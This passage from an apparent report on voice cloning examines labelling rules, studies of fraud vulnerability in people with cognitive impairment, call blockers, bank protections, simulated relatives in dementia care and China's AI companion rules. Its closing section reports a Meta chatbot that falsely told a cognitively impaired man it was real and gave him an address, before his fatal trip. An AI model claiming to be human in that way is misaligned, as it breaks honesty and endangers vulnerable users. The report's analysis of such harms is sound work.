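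A platform that requires labels can also take down an unlabelled replica without first deciding whether its claims are true. This would have helped Amron and Herbst, the doctors in the advertisement for a "miracle" cream, because a moderator can more easily judge whether a likeness is synthetic than whether a cream treats lipedema. India's rules give platforms a strong reason to act, because platforms that don't risk losing their own legal protection. The rules may also lead platforms to label or remove genuine recordings by mistake.

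Labels also protect people who use synthetic speech and video honestly. A newspaper that labels the clones of its podcast presenters can't easily be accused of passing them off as the real people, and listeners who dislike the clones can switch off.

Labels don't help every honest user. Sarah Ezekiel's friends know that she speaks through a device, and a notice before each conversation would only draw attention to her disability. The European exemption for personal use would cover those conversations, but not a phone call in which Ezekiel, an artist, sells a painting, because that is professional use. Whether she would have to give a buyer in Dublin a spoken notice depends on whether her voice "falsely" appears authentic when the words are her own. The Commission already regards some edits that improve accessibility as too minor to create a deep fake, and regulators should be equally lenient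 with speech devices.

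## Cognitive impairment and the risk of being deceived

Spoken notices, family code words and plans to hang up and call back all depend on the listener's memory, so voice cloning is probably especially dangerous for some people whose memory or judgment is failing. Nobody has tested this directly, however, and the best experiment on a related fraud gave a more complicated result.

### Four parts of vulnerability

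A person's vulnerability to fraud depends on at least four things. The first is exposure, or how often attempts at deception reach them. The second is susceptibility, or how likely they are to comply with an attempt that reaches them. The third is how much they could lose, which depends on how much money they control. The fourth is their ability to recover, which covers getting the money back, earning it again and getting over the shock.

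The first three multiply:

$$\text{expected yearly loss} = \text{attempts that get through} \times \text{chance of complying} \times \text{average loss}$$

A person who is less susceptible to deception can still lose far more if they receive more fraudulent calls and have access to more money. Suppose, using invented figures, that a woman with advanced dementia lives in a care home where staff answer the phone. One fraudulent call a year gets past them, she has an 80% chance of complying, and she has $100 to lose, so her expected loss is $80 a year. A man with slight memory trouble lives alone, takes ten such calls a year, complies with 5% of them and can transfer $5,000 each time, so his expected loss is $2,500 a year.

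Recovery doesn't fit into the product, because the same $2,500 may be a few weeks' work for one person and irreplaceable savings for another.

Exposure seems to matter in real impersonation frauds. *Age differences in trust and fraud* (Yang, Zhang and Yu, 2024) describes a comparison of older Japanese people who had and hadn't fallen victim to criminals posing as a friend, relative or employee. The victims were more likely to live alone, go out rarely and respond quickly to phone calls or visitors. They were also more confident that nobody could defraud them.

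Ignoring all unknown callers reduces exposure to scams, but some of the 37 people aged 70 to 94 in focus groups for *Intergenerational Support for Deepfake Scams Targeting Older Adults* (2025) missed urgent medical messages by doing so.

### Old age, impairment and disability

Most older people have no cognitive impairment, and researchers don't agree on whether fraudsters deceive older people more often than younger ones. Yang, Zhang and Yu list reasons to expect older people to be deceived less often, including evidence that they resist persuasion better and are more alert to risk.

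Mild cognitive impairment is a measurable decline in memory or thinking that leaves a person largely independent in daily life. Dementia is a decline severe enough to interfere with daily life. Some researchers add an earlier stage, subjective cognitive decline, in which people notice a lasting change that doesn't show up on tests.

Intellectual disability begins in childhood and isn't a decline in ability. A 25-year-old with an intellectual disability may remember a warning but struggle to judge whether a caller's story makes sense. None of the experiments below set out to test this group, so their results shouldn't be applied to it.

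Studies use "older" for very different ages. The older volunteers averaged 61 in one experiment on synthetic speech and almost 86 in the main experiment on fraudulent calls. Müller and Choong found no meaningful link between age and accuracy in their 2026 listening game, but that analysis covered players aged 18 to 49. Older players had done worse in the 2021 edition.

### A fictitious agency phones 644 people

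*Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams* (Yu, Mottola and colleagues, 2023) tested how people respond to an impostor instead of asking them how they would. The participants belonged to a long-running study of ageing at Rush University in Chicago, which had already assessed their cognition. Of the 644 participants, 82 had dementia.

In late 2021 the researchers invented a "US Retirement Protection Task Force". They sent each participant two letters about suspicious activity on a government file that affected Social Security and Medicare benefits. A live agent then tried twice to phone each participant, and participants could also call a number in the letters.

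The researchers counted participants as sceptical if they gave no personal information and either questioned the call or refused to cooperate. They counted everyone else they spoke to as "converted", whether the person gave the last four digits of their Social Security number, confirmed details of their account or only talked to the agent without showing doubt. Here, "complied" refers to everyone in the converted group, although it overstates what some of them did.

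Overall, 106 people, or 16.4%, complied. Nearly three-quarters of them gave personal information. The published counts also allow a comparison by dementia:

| | With dementia | Without dementia |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 82 | 562 |
| Answered or called in | 19 (23%) | 184 (33%) |
| Were sceptical | 4 | 93 |
| Complied | 15 | 91 |
| Share of those reached who complied | 79% | 49% |
| Share of all participants who complied | 18% | 16% |

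Participants with dementia were much more likely to comply once the agent reached them (second-to-last row), but the agent reached fewer of them. As a result, the overall share who complied (last row) was almost the same in both groups. Either row alone would give a misleading picture of how much dementia matters.

The 79% is based on only 19 people. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 54% to 94%, so the true rate could be only slightly above the 49% for people without dementia. If three of the 15 who complied had questioned the agent, the rate would have been 63%. The broad definition of compliance may also have inflated the 79%, because someone too confused to follow the call could count as complying by showing no doubt, even without handing anything over.

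Those 19 were also not a random selection of the people with dementia. Yu and colleagues suggest that severe impairment may leave people unable to respond to any approach, honest or not. In that case, the people who answered were probably less impaired than those who didn't. Relatives or staff may also have screened some calls.

A real fraudster would probably deceive more people, because the agent in the study used none of the usual pressure and spoke for an agency that nobody had heard of. The participants averaged 16 years of schooling and 92% were white, so the rates may not hold for other groups.

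A persistent fraudster could also overcome much of the difference in exposure. If the agent had repeated the whole approach five times, with the same chance of getting through each time, they would have reached about 73% of the people with dementia and 86% of the others. If the compliance rates had stayed the same, about 58% of those with dementia would have complied, compared with 43% of the rest. The assumption is too simple, because repeated calls won't reach someone whose carer answers every one. But the calculation shows why a small difference after two calls is not reassuring for someone who answers their own phone.

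In the experiment, 91 of the 106 people who complied did not have dementia, so it also doesn't support the idea that fraud is mainly a problem of dementia. Awareness of scams was a better guide to who complied. Those who complied scored lower for awareness than both the sceptical group and the people the agent never reached, and they still scored lowest when the researchers excluded everyone with dementia.

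### Milder decline

Several researchers suspect that the risk of being deceived rises with mild impairment and falls as impairment becomes severe. They reason that people with mild impairment have weaker judgment but still manage their own phones and money, while people with severe impairment have less contact with strangers. Sergeyev, Heller-Wight and colleagues call this pattern an inverted U in *Practical judgment in aging* (2026).

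*Mild Cognitive Decline Is a Risk Factor for Scam Vulnerability* (Ueno, Daiku and colleagues, 2021) is the study most often cited as evidence that vulnerability falls again as cognitive decline worsens. The researchers interviewed 50 older people in Japan with cognitive decline, some of whom had mild dementia, and 51 without decline. Participants rated themselves on statements such as "I am interested in tempting offers". Among those with decline, better general cognition went with higher vulnerability. People who did ten points better on a 70-point cognitive test scored about 1.6 points higher on a vulnerability scale with a maximum of 18.

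The two groups' average vulnerability scores were almost the same, 4.92 with cognitive decline and 4.62 without, and the difference could easily be due to chance. If cognitive decline were a risk factor, people with it should score clearly higher than people without it, so these results don't establish the claim in the paper's title.

Another, simpler explanation for the pattern within the impaired group is that people with worse cognition may be less able to recognise or report their own weaknesses, so they give themselves lower scores. Sergeyev and colleagues found something similar in 93 older Americans without dementia. Those who did better on a test of everyday judgment rated themselves as slightly more susceptible to scams, but according to their relatives and friends, they were less likely to have fallen for a scam or come close to it.

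Self-ratings can also miss how often people are exposed to scams. Men in the Japanese study had higher vulnerability scores than women, yet women made up 65% of fraud victims over 65 in national police figures. Ueno and colleagues suggest that older Japanese women may be at home more often to answer the phone. They had asked whether participants picked up as soon as it rang, but dropped that item because the answers didn't fit well with the rest of the scale.

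The evidence on mild cognitive impairment is mixed. In Sergeyev and colleagues' sample, the 30 people with mild cognitive impairment had worse judgment than the 30 with normal cognition, scoring an average of 34.4 out of 45 against 37.3, but the two groups rated their own susceptibility about the same. Informants rated the people with subjective decline as the most open to exploitation, though only their difference from the unimpaired group was statistically reliable. One woman in the study had bought bitcoin from someone who hijacked a distant relative's Facebook account and posed as the relative, without copying their voice or face.

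#### Signs before a diagnosis

*Phishing vulnerability compounded by older age* (Pehlivanoglu, Shoenfelt and colleagues, 2024) reports a study of 182 healthy adults aged 18 to 90. For 30 days the researchers sent two fake phishing e-mails a day to each person's inbox and recorded who opened them, clicked a link or submitted information. Participants also rated 40 e-mails, half of them safe. Older participants did worse in both the inbox test and the rating task.

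Participants also took tests of seven mental abilities and gave blood to be tested for APOE4, a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease, the most common cause of dementia. Among older carriers, those with poorer working memory (the ability to hold and manipulate information for a short time) were especially susceptible. Working memory made no such difference among non-carriers, and none of the other six abilities mattered in the same way. Only 46 participants carried the variant, and their average age was 42, so the finding depends on a small number of older carriers. Nobody in the study had been diagnosed with cognitive impairment.

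Reduced wariness may also be an early sign of dementia. The Alzheimer's Drug Discovery Foundation describes a study in which each one-point drop in scam awareness was associated with a 60% higher risk of later dementia and a 50% higher risk of mild cognitive impairment. According to NEJM Journal Watch, the study followed almost 1,000 people without dementia, with an average age of 81, for a median of six years. The two most predictive questions were whether people found it hard to end a phone call and whether they agreed that an offer that sounds too good to be true usually is.

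*Scam susceptibility is associated with a markedly accelerated onset of Alzheimer's disease* reports that people who were highly susceptible to scams developed Alzheimer's dementia at an average age of 90.9, compared with 98.2 for those with low susceptibility. The association remained after the researchers adjusted for general cognition. USC Dornsife reports that, among people aged 52 to 83 with no clinical signs of cognitive impairment, those who seemed more vulnerable to financial exploitation had a thinner entorhinal cortex, a brain region that Alzheimer's disease damages early.

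These findings are correlations, and most people who listen politely to salespeople aren't developing dementia. But if wariness fades before other symptoms appear, some people at higher risk have no diagnosis, and neither they nor their families have a reason to take precautions.

### How impairment could make a copy more convincing

Cognitive impairment might make people easier to deceive by changing how they hear a voice, how they see a face, or what they remember while the caller is talking. The evidence for each effect comes from different groups of people, and much of it comes from people with no impairment.

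**Speech melody.** Herrmann and Cui (2025), in *Impaired Prosodic Processing but Not Hearing Function*, asked younger and older adults whether sentences came from a human or a computer. The older adults mistook more of the computer voices for human ones. High-frequency hearing loss didn't seem to be the reason, because the gap remained when the researchers removed all sound above about 4,000 hertz.

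In a second experiment, 161 people also had to identify emotions from the way an actor said neutral words. Those who did better at this were also better at spotting computer speech, even after the researchers allowed for hearing and age group. Age still had an effect, so difficulty with speech melody explains only part of the difference between age groups. The computer voices were stock voices from Google, not clones. Dementia might make this difficulty worse, but the study doesn't show that it does, because the researchers excluded anyone who reported a neurological disease.

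**Synthetic faces.** In *When fakes feel real*, Washburn, Lin and colleagues (2026) showed photographs of real people and computer-made faces to 61 younger and 86 older adults, all cognitively healthy. Participants rated each face from −5 (certainly fake) to 5 (certainly real). Older participants rated the computer-made faces as more real than the real ones, with averages of 1.28 and 0.17. Younger participants did the same, but the difference was smaller, with averages of 0.43 and 0.18.

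The researchers removed synthetic faces with obvious flaws, as an impersonator presumably would. But the pictures showed people who don't exist, and a viewer who finds such a face convincing might still notice that a talking copy of their own son moves wrongly.

Some people with dementia lose the ability to recognise voices, which is called phonagnosia. People with the "associative" form can hear that two voices differ but can't tell which one they know or whose it is. Hailstone, Crutch and colleagues (2010), in *Progressive associative phonagnosia*, describe two patients with frontotemporal degeneration, a group of diseases that damage the front and sides of the brain.

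One patient, QR, was a 61-year-old hairdresser who could no longer recognise her children on the phone, although she still knew their faces. The other, KL, was a 72-year-old academic who had come to the clinic because he couldn't recognise faces. He hadn't complained about voices. The researchers played each of them 24 famous voices and 24 unfamiliar ones.

| | Famous voices called familiar | Unfamiliar voices called familiar |
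|---|---|---|
| QR | 15 of 24 | 14 of 24 |
| KL | 6 of 24 | 2 of 24 |

QR accepted strangers' voices almost as often as famous ones, while KL rejected most voices of both kinds. An impostor might therefore deceive QR easily, and KL might hang up on a real relative. Both could still recognise emotion in a voice, so someone with this disorder might hear that a caller is terrified but not know whether she is their daughter.

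A good clone would add little to the danger for such a listener, because an ordinary stranger's voice might deceive them just as well. The number of people affected is unknown. Gainotti (2025), in *Modality-Specific and Multimodal 'Associative' Forms of Face and Voice Recognition Disorders*, found only 22 suitable case reports of patients with damage to the front of the right temporal lobe. He notes that good tests of voice recognition are scarce, so clinicians may miss the problem, as KL's case suggests.

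Dementia often damages memory for recent events, so people who have it may forget warnings about fraud. Ueno and colleagues suggest that fraudsters can fill gaps in memory with information that suits them. For instance, a caller might say that the listener agreed to a payment last week. Asking personal questions to expose an impostor may also fail. In an example from McAfee, a man caught an impostor by asking about his dead grandmother, but this worked because he remembered that she had died.

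These are sensible inferences from the effects of memory loss, but none of the experiments described here measured how long people with impairment remember a warning about fraud. Extra demands on attention are also not always harmful. When Gohsen and colleagues played clips of real and cloned newsreaders, listeners were more accurate if they also saw related video footage.

### From impairment to greater harm

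The case for thinking that voice cloning harms people with cognitive impairment more than others depends on five claims:

1. Impersonators reach people with impairment about as often as they reach others.
2. People with impairment are more likely to comply once reached.
3. This is still true when the caller uses a clone of a familiar voice.
4. Each successful fraud costs them at least as much.
5. They find it harder to recover.

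The claim about exposure is doubtful for dementia, since the Rush agent reached a smaller share of people with dementia. It is more plausible for mild impairment, because people who live independently usually answer their own phones. Where someone lives and whether someone else answers the phone probably affect exposure more than the diagnosis does.

The Rush experiment supports the claim about compliance for dementia, despite the small numbers. For mild cognitive impairment, the support comes mainly from tests of judgment and reports by relatives, while studies using self-ratings have had conflicting results.

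No published study appears to have tested people with cognitive impairment on cloned voices, so their risk of being deceived by one has to be inferred from other research. *You Creep! It Really Worked!* mentions no impairment among the people who received its staged calls. The largest experiment on AI voices in scam calls, *AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers*, recruited 4,100 people to represent American adults who use the internet. Of those who heard a cloned voice playing a sister in distress, 36.1% said they would or might comply. But a sample of internet users probably includes few people with dementia, and the participants were judging a recording, not answering a call from their own sister.

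The inference could fail if impairment makes people easier to deceive with any voice, because a better copy might then help the impersonator more with everyone else. Suppose an ordinary impostor convinces 80% of listeners with dementia and 50% of those without it, and a good clone raises both figures to 85%. The clone has added 5 percentage points of risk for the first group and 35 for the second. Impaired listeners may also have little room to do worse at matching voices, since the listeners in Barrington and colleagues' study already took a clone for the real speaker about 80% of the time.

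The opposite is also possible. Lavan and colleagues point out that people have detailed and robust memories of the voices of partners and friends, so a clone that fools strangers may be less convincing to someone who knows the speaker well. If dementia weakens those memories, it removes a protection that other relatives still have. Only an experiment could show which effect is larger.

It would be hard to justify a study that made a person with dementia believe their daughter was in danger. Even the Rush researchers, who had an ethics board's approval to deceive participants without asking for further consent, used a much less alarming story about benefits. In a gentler test, researchers could ask people with impairment and their relatives for permission, then play them recordings of family members mixed with clones and strangers' voices, much as Hailstone and colleagues did with famous voices.

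Older people in general report larger losses to fraud than younger people do, but this doesn't show that cognitive impairment increases the loss. A person with impairment whose daughter manages the bank account may have little to lose, while someone with undiagnosed decline may still control their life savings.

The difficulty of recovering from fraud is the most convincing part of the argument after compliance. Yu and colleagues note that older people have limited means of recovering, and that fraud is associated with depression, hospital stays, loss of independence and early death. Some of that association may arise because people in poor health are easier to defraud. But a retired person usually can't earn the money again, and victims may forget what happened or hide it because they fear losing control of their own affairs. Both delay reporting, which gives the bank less chance of stopping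 the payment.

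## Protecting people with cognitive impairment without taking away their choices

Some victims hide a fraud because they fear losing control of their affairs. That fear is reasonable, because the surest way to stop someone paying an impersonator is to take away their phone and bank card. Whether anyone may do that depends first on which decisions the person can still make.

### Capacity and support

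A person's decision-making capacity can vary with the decision and the time of day. A woman might be able to decide in the morning whether to give her grandson £50, but be too tired and confused that evening to decide whether to sell her house. A diagnosis of dementia therefore doesn't settle whether she has capacity. Under England's Mental Capacity Act 2005, an unwise decision isn't in itself evidence of incapacity, and someone who can retain the relevant information only briefly may still be able to decide. Being deceived doesn't prove incapacity either, as the Arup employee's 15 transfers show.

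In supported decision-making, someone helps the person understand a choice and the person makes it, whereas in substituted decision-making someone else makes it for them. A daughter who helps her father check a suspicious letter with the bank is supporting his decision. If she has legal power over his account and refuses the payment the letter requests, she is making the decision for him. The United Nations committee on disability rights wants countries to replace substituted decision-making altogether. That goes too far for people who can't follow any explanation, because someone still has to make necessary decisions for them, such as paying their bills.

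### What each protection asks of the person

Training and code words rely on memory when fear makes it least reliable. Most of the other protections in the table don't rely on memory, though some still require judgement.

| Protection | What the person must do | What can get past it | What it costs them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Remember the warning and apply it | An unfamiliar story | Time |
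| Code word | Remember the word, and to ask for it | A plausible excuse | Little |
| Call screening | Judge who is calling | A cloned voice giving a relative's name | An extra step for new callers |
| Approved-caller list | Nothing during the call | A spoofed number that is on the list | Genuine calls from other numbers |
| Payment delay | Nothing | Cash, or a story that outlasts the delay | Late payments in real emergencies |
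| Trusted contact | Choose someone beforehand | A contact who is away or dishonest | Some privacy |
| Bank reimbursement | Report the loss, perhaps with help | Payments outside the scheme | No lost freedom, but a wait for the money |

### Call blocking

The trueCall device plugs in between a landline phone and its socket and lets approved callers straight through. According to Neighbourhood Watch Scotland, in the looser setting a caller on neither the safe list nor the block list has to record a name, and the user decides whether to accept the call. An impersonator could record a grandson's name in a clone of his voice.

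trueCall's strict setting turns unlisted callers away with a message. In one example, from the Health and Care Knowledge Center's *trueCall Secure Nuisance Call Blocker*, callers must ring a relative or carer, or enter a code. A caller who spoofs an approved number can still get through, although the Chartered Trading Standards Institute's trade directory entry, *trueCall*, says that the setting for people with dementia offers 100% protection.

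British authorities have offered free call blockers to people with dementia who receive scam or nuisance calls, according to Neighbourhood Watch. The most detailed evaluation, the National Trading Standards Scams Team's *Call Blocking 2019* (2021), covers a wider group, so it can't show how well the devices work for people with dementia. It describes 1,084 units installed by April 2020. The average applicant was 75, and 61% of applications came from people who wanted a unit for themselves.

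Over six months, the units stopped 98,701 of 99,194 scam or nuisance calls, or 99.5%. The 493 that got through amount to less than one for every two homes. But that percentage doesn't measure how many wanted calls were lost. About 184,500 wanted calls came in. If another 1% of wanted callers had rung from an unlisted number and given up, users would have lost about 1,900 calls, almost four times the number of unwanted calls that got through, and some of the lost calls might have come from a hospital.

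Before installation, 228 applicants said they had lost money to such calls. Three months after installation, none of the 529 users the team surveyed reported a new loss. This is encouraging, but the evaluation compared users with their own past, and people probably apply for a blocker after an unusually bad run of calls. Someone with dementia might also forget a loss. The same doubts apply to the wellbeing scores of 181 volunteers, which rose on average from 21.1 to 26, slightly above the national average of 25.2.

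The claimed saving of £20.2 million is much less believable. The evaluation gets £13.1 million of this by assuming that each household would otherwise have lost £3,028 a year for 4.4 years and that the device blocks 91% of scam calls. It then adds health costs. But if all 228 previous victims had lost £7,198, the average among the 76 who gave a figure, their combined losses would have been £1.6 million.

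Smaller projects also report many blocked calls. Scoop's *Scam call-blocking device proves its worth* describes a trial in 11 New Zealand households in which trueCall blocked 98% of unwanted calls. South Perrott Parish Council's *FREE Scam Call Blockers for Vulnerable Residents* (2026) reports that 25 units in Dorset stopped 1,962 nuisance calls and an estimated three scams, or one scam for every 654 nuisance calls. The number of blocked calls is therefore a poor measure of how much fraud a device prevents. None of these figures shows how often the devices stop cloned-voice calls, and a landline device can't stop a call to a mobile.

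A call blocker can restore some independence as well as restrict it. One parent told the National Trading Standards Scams Team that their autistic son could now answer the phone. Nation.Cymru reports that in Carmarthenshire a niece found her 85-year-old aunt searching desperately for her bank card while a scam caller was on the line. Trading standards officers first gave the aunt a device that filtered calls. When some callers got past it, the officers switched to allowing only approved callers, which the niece said worked brilliantly. Starting with the looser setting was sensible, because the stricter one also blocks old friends whose numbers nobody has added.

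### Delays, trusted contacts and refunds

A payment delay works because it gives somebody time to reach the real person, which usually exposes the impersonation. Since October 2024, British banks have been able to hold a payment for up to 72 hours longer than usual if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. The American brokerage regulator FINRA lets firms hold a suspicious withdrawal for an initial 15 business days. Its rule covers clients aged 65 and over, and younger adults whose impairment leaves them unable to protect their own interests.

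FINRA also expects firms to ask customers for a trusted contact, someone the firm may call if it suspects exploitation. The role gives the contact no power to move money or refuse a payment, so the customer has support but still makes the decision. A dishonest relative can also do less damage as a trusted contact than with control of the account.

Reimbursement leaves the customer free to pay anyone. Under British rules that took effect in October 2024, banks must generally refund victims tricked into making a domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000 a claim. They can refuse a customer who was grossly negligent, unless vulnerability affected the customer's ability to protect themselves. The rules don't cover cash or transfers abroad, so a British victim who wired cash to Mexico, as Deborah Del Mastro did, would not be entitled to a refund. A refund also doesn't undo the hours of terror a victim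 may have gone through. And because banks bear the cost, they have a reason to refuse payments from customers they consider risky, which could again restrict those customers' choices.

### Does higher risk justify restriction?

The argument for restricting someone's phone or money runs roughly as follows:

1. People with cognitive impairment are more likely than others to pay an impersonator.
2. They often can't replace what they lose.
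3. Controlling their calls or money would prevent most of these losses.
4. The freedom they give up matters less than the losses prevented.
5. So relatives or banks may impose the controls.

A retired teacher with mild cognitive impairment might get a call at midnight from her grandson, whose car really has broken down. His phone is dead, so he rings from a garage and asks her for £400. She can afford it, understands what it is for and wants to help.

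Controls meant to stop voice-cloning fraud can also block a genuine request for help. Suppose a grandson needs money and calls his grandmother, who has cognitive impairment, from a number she hasn't approved. If her phone accepts only approved callers, it won't ring, and he has to find his aunt's number. Even if he reaches his grandmother, she can't send the money if the aunt controls the account and is asleep.

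The first premise is weaker for her than for someone with dementia, because the evidence on mild impairment is mixed. The argument fails at the fourth premise. Suppose, with invented numbers, that over ten years she receives four urgent requests in a familiar voice, and three are real. A ban on urgent payments would prevent one fraud, but it would also stop her from helping three times. The money is hers, and being useful to a grandchild may matter more to her than £400.

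Checking the facts someone is relying on is also different from overriding their aims. This grandmother still wants to help her grandson, and the impersonator is lying about who is asking. Ringing another relative to check would help her do what she wants, whereas taking away her card would stop her. While she is well, she could agree with her bank and family that small payments go through at once and that large payments to a new account wait until someone she has chosen confirms them. If the limit were £500, the £400 would reach the garage that night. She could still lose £400 to fraud, but she is entitled to take that risk.

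Defenders of restriction can reply that nobody can assess capacity during a phone call, and that the savings are gone by the time a doctor has done so. This is a good argument for a short delay, since a late payment can usually still be made and stolen money often can't be recovered, but it doesn't justify permanent control. The case for restriction is stronger if a woman still wants to pay a caller imitating her grandson while her real grandson is standing beside her, because she may then be unable to use the information that the caller is an impostor. Someone else could reasonably refuse that payment, but would need further evidence before taking over her shopping.

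### A relative's voice used to comfort

Carers can also use a familiar voice to calm someone with dementia. In simulated presence therapy, which long predates voice cloning, a relative typically records one side of a telephone conversation about happy memories and leaves gaps for the answers. Staff can play the same recording many times to a resident who doesn't remember hearing it. The recording is genuine, but if the resident believes her daughter is on the line, playing it is impersonation in the wide sense, as it is when someone passes off an old voicemail as a live call.

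There is little evidence that it works. A review by Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical research, found only three trials, with 144 participants in total. The effect on behaviour was mixed and depended on how researchers measured it. Two trials also tested music chosen for the person, and neither found a significant difference between the music and the recordings. The reviewers rated the evidence as very low quality. All three trials used recordings made by relatives or stand-ins, so they can't show what an interactive clone would do.

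There is still a serious case for using a faked call to comfort someone. A resident screaming for her daughter at three in the morning is suffering, and staff may have little else to offer except a sedative. If her daughter loves her and would say so, the message is true even though the call isn't real. Some people would also agree to such calls for themselves if asked while they could still decide.

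The resident, however, doesn't know she is talking to a clone, and she can't object to a deception she hasn't noticed. A clone that answers back is riskier than a recording because it can promise a Sunday visit that the daughter never agreed to. A convincing substitute could also give a busy family or an understaffed home an excuse for fewer real visits. Regular calls from the clone might even teach the resident to trust any caller who sounds like her daughter, which a fraudster could exploit. If music works just as well, staff have little reason to deceive her.

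Staff may be able to provide much of the comfort honestly. A nurse can say "Anna has sent you a message" before playing it, and repeat the introduction each time. If Anna wrote the words, even a cloned voice would be closer to Sarah Ezekiel's speech device than to an impersonation. The resident may still forget the introduction and answer as though Anna were there. This is better than deliberate deception because the nurse tried to prevent the misunderstanding, but staff who rely on the resident forgetting are not being honest either.

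Anna's permission covers the use of her voice, but her mother also has a say in what she hears. A woman who can't manage her savings may still be able to decide whether to listen to a message. If she can't, wishes she expressed earlier should guide whoever decides for her, and staff should stop playing it if the voice upsets her. Anna shouldn't make that decision alone if the clone would spare her from visiting. Using a dead husband's voice raises more serious problems, because he can't agree to the words, and the illusion that he is on the phone depends on his widow believing he is alive.

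### China's rules on simulated relatives

China came close to banning commercial services that simulate older users' relatives. In December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules on human-like AI services (*国家互联网信息办公室关于《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见的通知*, 2025). Article 13 would have barred providers from simulating an older user's relatives or people with a specific relationship to the user.

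The final rules, issued on 10 April 2026 and in force since 15 July, contain no such ban. Geopolitechs' *China Rolls Out Interim Regulations on AI Human-Like Interaction Services* lists the ban among the restrictions that regulators dropped. The full text, which the Japanese law firm City-Yuwa translated in *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), forbids virtual relatives and partners only for minors. For older users, Article 15 requires providers to give guidance on healthy use, display risk warnings prominently and respond promptly to requests for help. A company may therefore simulate an older user's son if it follows the rules that protect the son's voice and likeness.

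The company must also make clear that the user is dealing with AI. If it finds that a user is facing or has suffered a serious financial loss, or is in life-threatening danger, it must intervene and tell a guardian or emergency contact. Unlike the warnings, this doesn't depend on the user's memory. The rules cover services that offer the public continuing emotional interaction, so they probably don't apply to a nurse who plays a single recorded message.

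Dong and Wang (2026), two legal scholars at Xiamen University, object in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* that the rules sort users by age and ignore their mental condition. A healthy 70-year-old gets special treatment, while a 40-year-old with an intellectual disability doesn't. They propose that users with an intellectual disability or mental health problems should name a contact person to help them make decisions, not to restrict their access. But their draft clause would require the contact's consent before a provider could offer such users emotional companionship. This would give the contact a veto, so someone meant to support the user's decisions could easily end up making them instead.

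Some older people may have lost simulated relatives that the rules allow. Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* (2026) reports that ByteDance and Alibaba ended the companion features in their main chatbots on the day the rules took effect. Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* describes users mourning personas modelled on dead relatives. Smaller apps kept running, so some users may have moved to services with fewer safeguards.

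### A chatbot that said it was real

A machine can mislead a person with cognitive impairment without copying anyone. In August 2025, Reuters published Jeff Horwitz's account of Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old from New Jersey who had suffered a stroke almost a decade earlier. The Independent's *Cognitively impaired man traveled to NYC to meet Facebook chatbot* reports that he had recently got lost while walking near home. He had been messaging "Big sis Billie", a chatbot made by Meta, Facebook's owner.

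According to Futurism, when he asked the chatbot whether it was real, it replied "I'm REAL and I'm sitting here blushing because of YOU!" and gave him an address and a door code. One night in March 2025, he set out for New York to meet it, although his daughter had begged him to stay at home. He fell in a car park near a railway station and severely injured his head and neck. SAN's *76-year-old man dies after trying to meet Kendall Jenner-inspired chatbot* reports that he died on 28 March after three days on life support.

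The exchange was in text and Billie was an invented persona, so this wasn't impersonation by voice clone. IBTimes UK's *Who Is 'Big Sis Billie'?* reports Meta's statement that Billie "does not purport to be Kendall Jenner", the celebrity who inspired the persona. A detector of synthetic speech wouldn't have helped, and there was no real Billie whom Wongbandue could have called to expose the deception.

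He did ask the right question, though, and the chatbot gave him a false answer. Meta could have prevented that answer without restricting him. A rule that a chatbot must never claim to be human would put the burden on the company, and would work even for a user who had forgotten every earlier warning.
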